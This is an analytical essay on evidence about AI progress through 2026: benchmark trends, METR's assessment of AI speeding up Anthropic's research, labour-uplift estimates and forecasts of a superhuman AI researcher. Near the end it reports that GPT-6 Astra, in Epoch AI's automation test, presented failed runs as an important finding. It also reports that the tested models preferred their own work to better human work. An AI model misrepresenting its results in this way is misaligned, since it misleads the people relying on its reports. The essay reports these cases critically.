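It is easy to see an upward bend in a noisy chart, and a flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI dealt with this by testing curves on data they had not yet seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
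- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems

Epoch AI compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady exponential growth in time horizons because Epoch AI had taken their logarithms. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could change slope once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a specific date.

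Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the models released before a cut-off date and measuring its error in predicting the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024. The main conclusions held under all four ways Epoch AI prepared the data, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

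Progress sped up on three of the four measures. For these, the two-line curve predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test shows that progress accelerated but not what shape the acceleration took. The shape matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply a higher but constant speed from now on, while an exponential or a hyperbola fitted to the same data implies that the speed keeps rising.

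The three results also aren't independent. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, and all three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where labs have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that horizons on the companies' own messy work are far shorter, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would imply.

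WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which labs have recently trained them. The lack of acceleration would therefore fit the idea that the speed-up is limited to what labs train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of pace.

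Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months too late to have caused the change in the ECI if the April date is right. But that date was estimated from a few dozen models and could easily be off by a few months. In the same period, labs also used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

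### A single jump or a lasting change?

When Greenblatt estimated the faster pace of 2025, he thought it might be an illusion, because the figures also fit a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, followed by growth close to the old rate. Later results allow a rough test. METR put o3's horizon at about two hours. If the best horizon had then doubled every seven months, it would have been about 6.6 hours in April 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, reached at least 16 hours, and the bottom of its confidence interval, 8.5 hours, is also above 6.6.

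o3's horizon is uncertain too. At the top of its own range, 3 hours 21 minutes, the old rate would give 11 hours, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview. So a return to the old rate after o3 is not impossible, but it requires METR to have underestimated one model and overestimated the other. Three doublings in twelve months is the simpler reading, and it means that the faster growth lasted for at least a year after the jump.

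In the spring of 2026, Todd suspected that progress might have accelerated again. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But outsiders who converted its score to Epoch AI's scale found it roughly on trend.

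Todd considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. Second, the company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, bringing forward progress that would have come later. Third, the model might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that make every further increase in task length easier. Fourth, AI might already have been making Anthropic's research several times faster. Todd thought the first two most plausible. He wrote that the model's 80% horizon would help to decide, because it should be about six hours if Mythos Preview really was six months of progress in two.

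METR's figure of 3.1 hours was about half that. At the recent pace, one doubling takes roughly three and a half months, so using METR's figure leaves around two and a half months' worth of progress in two calendar months. That is close to trend, given how noisy these estimates are.

The ECI shows the same thing over a longer period. From November 2025 to September 2026, the top score rose at about the same rate as it had since late 2024, 14 points a year, so by this measure AI progressed at the same pace in 2026 as in 2025.

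Public scores may not yet reflect a very recent change. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed results for three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. One model is again not enough to distinguish a new trend from a single good result.

Revenue is the one measure that seems to be accelerating continuously. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But combined revenue can accelerate even when no company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold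 in the third, only because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share probably explains much of the acceleration.

People who expect growth in time horizons to keep getting faster usually argue that each doubling should be easier than the last, because someone who can plan a project of several weeks and recover from mistakes already has much of what a project of several months requires. A reader of Todd's article objected that handling multi-week tasks well doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a software project lasting years. Reinforcement learning also becomes slower as tasks get longer, because a model must finish an attempt before it can learn from the result.

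Greenblatt saw a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would halve his expected doubling time for horizons, from 170 days to 85, before models could reliably do month-long tasks. He said Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%. Horizons have since doubled about every 105 days, much faster than Greenblatt expected. But the pace has been fairly steady, which is not what would be expected if the skills argument were right.

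### Compute and algorithms

How long the faster pace can last depends on what is causing it. Labs improve their models partly by using more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) and partly through algorithmic progress (better methods and data that achieve the same result with fewer operations).

Gains in computing power and algorithmic efficiency multiply together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a lab can match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Similarly, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 with 2024 methods.

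Other estimates differ widely. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found an improvement of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The earlier study considered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the later estimate includes the training that follows. The later estimate also describes how much less compute any developer needs each year to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods and even from its models' answers, so the compute needed to catch up may fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

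In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, in an essay about how labs might limit their own speed (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer than 10^26, as 机器之心 reported.

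This is one company's account, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and Mythos Preview may well be one that Anthropic trained with unusually large amounts of compute. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. But if Kaplan is right, anyone who judges AI progress by the size of the largest training runs will underestimate its speed. Studies that relied on the inflated public estimates will also have overstated compute's contribution to progress and understated that of algorithms.

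Kaplan's conclusion broadly agrees with *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and compute accounts for the rest, those shares imply that training compute grows only 1.6- to 3.3-fold a year.

Compute still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates must be proportional. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, it would halve on a logarithmic scale, and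 time horizons that had doubled every seven months would take 14 months to double.

The model assumes that AI cannot speed up software research without more compute. It also treats the growth rate of time horizons as constant through 2025, but METR and Epoch AI found that growth sped up in 2024. If compute growth did not also speed up then, something else must have changed.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the faster pace, and its effect may be temporary. Suppose a lab's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and over two years the lab raises the share it spends on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back towards fourfold a year. The faster pace would last as long as labs could keep shifting compute to reinforcement learning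 from other kinds of training, rather than being a single jump or a permanent change.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown for this reason and includes a projection in which horizons return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. AI's contribution to research could offset some of that slowdown, which is one reason for the interest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no slowdown yet, but a trend line covering two years or more would barely change if a slowdown had begun in the autumn.

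## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI labs use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model can help a lab build the next one sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it the main driver of recent advances, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

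AI research acceleration is how much faster overall progress goes because of AI, while labour uplift is how much AI multiplies the effective work of researchers. The uplift must be larger than the acceleration, because research also takes compute. A researcher who writes code ten times faster may still wait a week for a training run to finish. The best available estimate is that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress roughly 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, but most of the evidence for this estimate is secret.

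### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate comes from the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test the models itself.

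METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

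At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Changing that assumption can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

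METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores distort the comparison, and the higher estimate is presumably more accurate.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR is unsure how far they reflect broader abilities, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated. The overall estimate of a roughly twofold speedup also rests on interviews and internal measures. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with it.

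The result seems to conflict with the public ECI, whose top score rose no faster in 2026 than in 2025. The two differ partly because the public index leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A lab that starts behind its competitors can also speed up for a while without speeding up the overall frontier.

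### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

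The interviews show why it is hard to settle how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

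Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for a future model and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

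Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the disagreement, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other labs go faster.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was due to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

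### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaching it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

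Anthropic's statements moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a lasting doubling due to AI. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In a filing in early November, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

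METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public document understated what was happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

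That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR measured the speed-up from a period that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as the policy's. Reasonable analyses also give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide a range to tell whether the true figure is just above or just below 2.

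### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra's article works out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Her calculation has three steps.

She starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better methods had to supply all the extra speed. If methods normally account for a share s of progress, and overall progress becomes a times as fast, then:

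required speed-up in methods = 1 + (a − 1) / s

When a is 2, this gives 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds. Cotra suggests 2.5–3, then widens the range to 2–3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step concerns how researchers find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important and combine by a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function:

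speed of finding methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI multiplies labour but leaves the supply of compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up. Making methods improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra assumes that good ideas get harder to find. A lab that doubles its speed also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so each further improvement takes more work. Hiring still adds people at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the new pace. If the uplift stopped growing, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate. She guesses that the uplift must be about ten after several months of faster progress.

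An uplift of ten means that AI helps as much as if each researcher could do ten days of work each day, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times faster. That is much more than ten times as many staff would help, because large teams spend time coordinating and get in each other's way.

The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Using the formulas above, and assuming that methods account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress, the uplift needed before ideas get harder is:

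| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, so by this reasoning almost any uplift from 2 to 25 is possible.

A calculation from July gives a much lower figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumed that coding had taken up half of researchers' time and that AI did not help with the other half. The same kind of formula then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8. Kwa's best estimate was slightly lower, about 2.5, because AI probably helps most with the least important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many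 lines as a person would for the same function, the estimate falls to around 2.

A tenfold uplift by October would be hard to get from code alone, because under Kwa's assumptions it would take 100 times as much useful code. It could also come from, say, 20 times as much code and five times as much of everything else researchers do. So if Cotra's figure is right, AI must be helping a great deal with choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, or its help with code must have grown enormously since the spring.

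### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Whether it compounds depends on how fast AI's contribution grows compared with how fast research gets harder.

Suppose each improvement of a given size in AI doubles a lab's effective research effort, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI keeps doubling the lab's research effort.

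*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He revised his view of the other two only slightly, because compute could still limit what extra labour achieves and ideas could still run short.

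He therefore draws a strong conclusion about when AI will be able to do all AI research, but he is unsure whether progress will then run away. Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### New forecasts for 2027

Within five days, METR's assessment had led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives 1.72. The group puts this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it had judged overall progress in August to be slower than in the scenario.

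The estimate was unlikely under the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

The group's main forecast concerns a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now extrapolated in several ways:

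| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
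| Davidson's simple model, if the loop is strong enough to run without more compute | during 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

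These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's data, and the February date assumes METR's estimate is correct. A model that gave an event less than a 4% chance is also a weak guide to what happens afterward, because only its most extreme runs include the event.

Someone who trusted the model might doubt the measurement instead. Suppose that person gave a 4% chance to an acceleration this large, and thought METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not:

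chance that it is real = (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The AI Futures Project had good reasons to trust its model less than this. Correcting and rebuilding the model had already moved its forecast dates by years, and METR had seen evidence the forecasters had not seen. But anyone who accepts METR's estimate should also accept its uncertainty, and an acceleration of 1.3 would have been unsurprising under either that estimate or the old model.

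Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his mind less than most because he had already believed the labs' accounts of rapid acceleration.

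The forecasters are also in close contact. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and the AI Futures Project used Davidson's model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

Perhaps the most serious objection is that Anthropic is getting the same boost OpenAI got a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, points out that the speed-up of the whole frontier in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same amount, and the change is visible even in the public ECI scores.

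On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning gave each lab a one-time speed-up of about 2x, at different times. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough to do much research. Agents may not be needed to explain Anthropic's similar speed-up either.

METR already accepts much of this, since it attributes the start of the acceleration largely to factors other than AI. The two explanations differ on why the faster pace has lasted. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, and OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well over a year without much help from agents. The catch-up explanation fits the public evidence about as well as METR's does.

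If Anthropic sped up because it was catching up, its progress should stay near the new rate or slow down as the gains from reinforcement learning run out. If it sped up because of AI, and AI keeps improving, its progress should accelerate further.

### How reliable are reports from staff?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate of ten. But the employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

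People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found the results of little use for judging risk, because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI sped up all their work that much.

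Respondents may also be estimating how much faster they work rather than how much more valuable their work is. In a wider survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Exaggeration matters less for a forecast that extends a trend. Self-reported uplift rose threefold in seven months, from a median of 4 at Anthropic in March to an average of 12 in the Slack survey in October. If people always overstated the uplift by a factor of three, correcting for it would push back the forecast date for any given level by only about seven months. The bigger risk is that the exaggeration has grown or that the two surveys measured different things.

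METR's main result doesn't depend on the polls. They matter more for Cotra's cross-check and for the AI Futures Project's extrapolation to mid-2028, the latest date on its list.

### Could compute become the bottleneck?

Faster coding is of limited use if experiments still have to wait for computers. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI can cut the time to prepare and debug an experiment from days to hours, but that running it still takes chips, power and clean data. As researchers work faster, the queue for these resources gets longer.

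Davidson replies that Anthropic has already become about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in compute. If compute were a strict limit, extra labour should have made little difference. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks.

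Davidson's reply works only if AI labour caused the acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused it, the past year is weak evidence of what happens when labour rises and compute does not. Even if AI labour was the cause, a limit could appear later. Some methods may work only in very large models, so labs cannot discover them without larger training runs.

How soon compute starts to limit research also depends on how much weight it has relative to labour. Kwa uses an estimate by Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights and a fixed amount of compute, ten times as much labour makes research 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Extra labour has diminishing returns in this formula but always speeds up research. Other formulas have a ceiling, beyond which extra labour achieves nothing, and the data so far can't show which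 kind is right at an uplift of 100.

### One company and one year

If AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar speedup, since its models are nearly as capable. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous commenter, argues that figures OpenAI published in November count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had increased roughly eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

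If compute were already limiting research, we would expect the number of experiments to stay flat, as it did. But this doesn't show that progress had stalled, since researchers may have been running larger experiments or choosing better ones. Much of the growth in AI use had also happened in the previous four months, too recently to have much effect on released models. OpenAI's figures are a reason to be cautious about applying METR's estimate to other labs, though the two measure different things.

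At Anthropic, the trend rests on a year of data and a small number of models. Another pseudonymous post, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways. One good fit was a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate, so some of the 1.9 may come from a single large model. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 for most of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would mean progress was still speeding up at the end of the year. But dprkay also thinks the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

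The growth in researchers' use of AI may also be unsustainable. dprkay estimates that by mid-August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most were each using at least $7,500 worth a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if it costs OpenAI a tenth of that, OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings unless AI gets cheaper to run.

However, the AI Futures Project's extrapolation of research taste gives a date in the second half of 2027 even though it assumes that AI keeps improving at the recent rate, with no extra speed from automation. Sceptics of that date have to show that progress will slow, or that AI is further from replacing researchers than the forecasters think.

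## Where has progress been slower than expected?

AI has fallen short of expectations mainly in open-ended work, where no program can check the answer, and in how much time it saved skilled programmers in early 2025. Its effects on the wider economy have also been small so far, but most forecasters predicted that.

### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and it disappointed many people. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford considered it a small step in intelligence, whereas GPT-3, GPT-4 and o3 had each shocked people. The name was part of the problem. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but users compared it with o3, which had come out only four months earlier.

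Ryan Greenblatt's reaction is more informative because he spelled out what faster progress would have looked like. At the start of 2025, he thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might make progress very fast. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, a Cybench score of 75% to 80% and a nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

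One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, a single model that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. A reply on Redwood Research's blog, evidently from Greenblatt, said that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5, whose release had only prompted the article.

Progress over the next few months was closer to the fast pace he had just judged less likely. The Cybench record reached 82% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5 came out, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

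Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days. METR's revised tasks put GPT-5's horizon 55% higher, at about 3.5 hours, and eight months of growth at his rate gives:

3.5 × 2^(243/170) = 9.4 hours in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that month, although the measurement is too uncertain to prove Greenblatt wrong on its own. But he also gave only about a 25% chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, because that would take a doubling every 96 days. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 105 days, the horizon would pass 167 hours, roughly a working month, in December 2027, so the milestone he thought unlikely is now about on trend.

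SWE-bench Verified is a better example of a real shortfall, since at the end of 2025 the record was seven points below the median forecast. Faulty problems probably don't explain the gap, because Epoch AI found that the models it had tested could solve 87% of the problems between them, although no single model came close to that.

Solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests may not be good enough for real use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to research showing that many of them would not be accepted into the actual software project.

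### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a paid freelance project from start to finish. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total. They include architectural drawings, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

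| Date | Best AI system | Score | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while Clark and The Decoder give 16.1%. Anthropic reported the November score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

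The first result fell clearly short of the expectation that general-purpose agents would join the workforce in 2025. Scores have risen quickly since then. On the log-odds scale, the record rose by about 2.0 in the first eight or nine months and 1.3 in the next four, so the pace may have increased. But six projects are too few to estimate the starting point precisely, and the July tests used better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

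AI is still far better at mathematics than at the client projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath in June 2026 and about 16% on the Remote Labor Index a month later. Even a score of 41.3% on the index means that a client would have to reject or repair most of the projects. In the early tests, 45.6% of the failed projects were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, according to a comment on Epoch AI's newsletter.

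Even a much higher score wouldn't show that AI could replace freelancers, who also have to find out what a client wants and deal with changes. In February 2026, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that the tasks in benchmarks of this kind were too self-contained to indicate full automation, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

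In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Its staff know what they would accept from a colleague on such tasks, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

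The group tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. Two Claude models did meet the standard for contractors at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

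In the October test, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy but still produced a chart with far too much information.

Mistakes like these make partial scores hard to interpret. A report that meets 82% of the requirements may save its reader little time, because someone still has to find the errors, and the missing 18% may be the hardest part.

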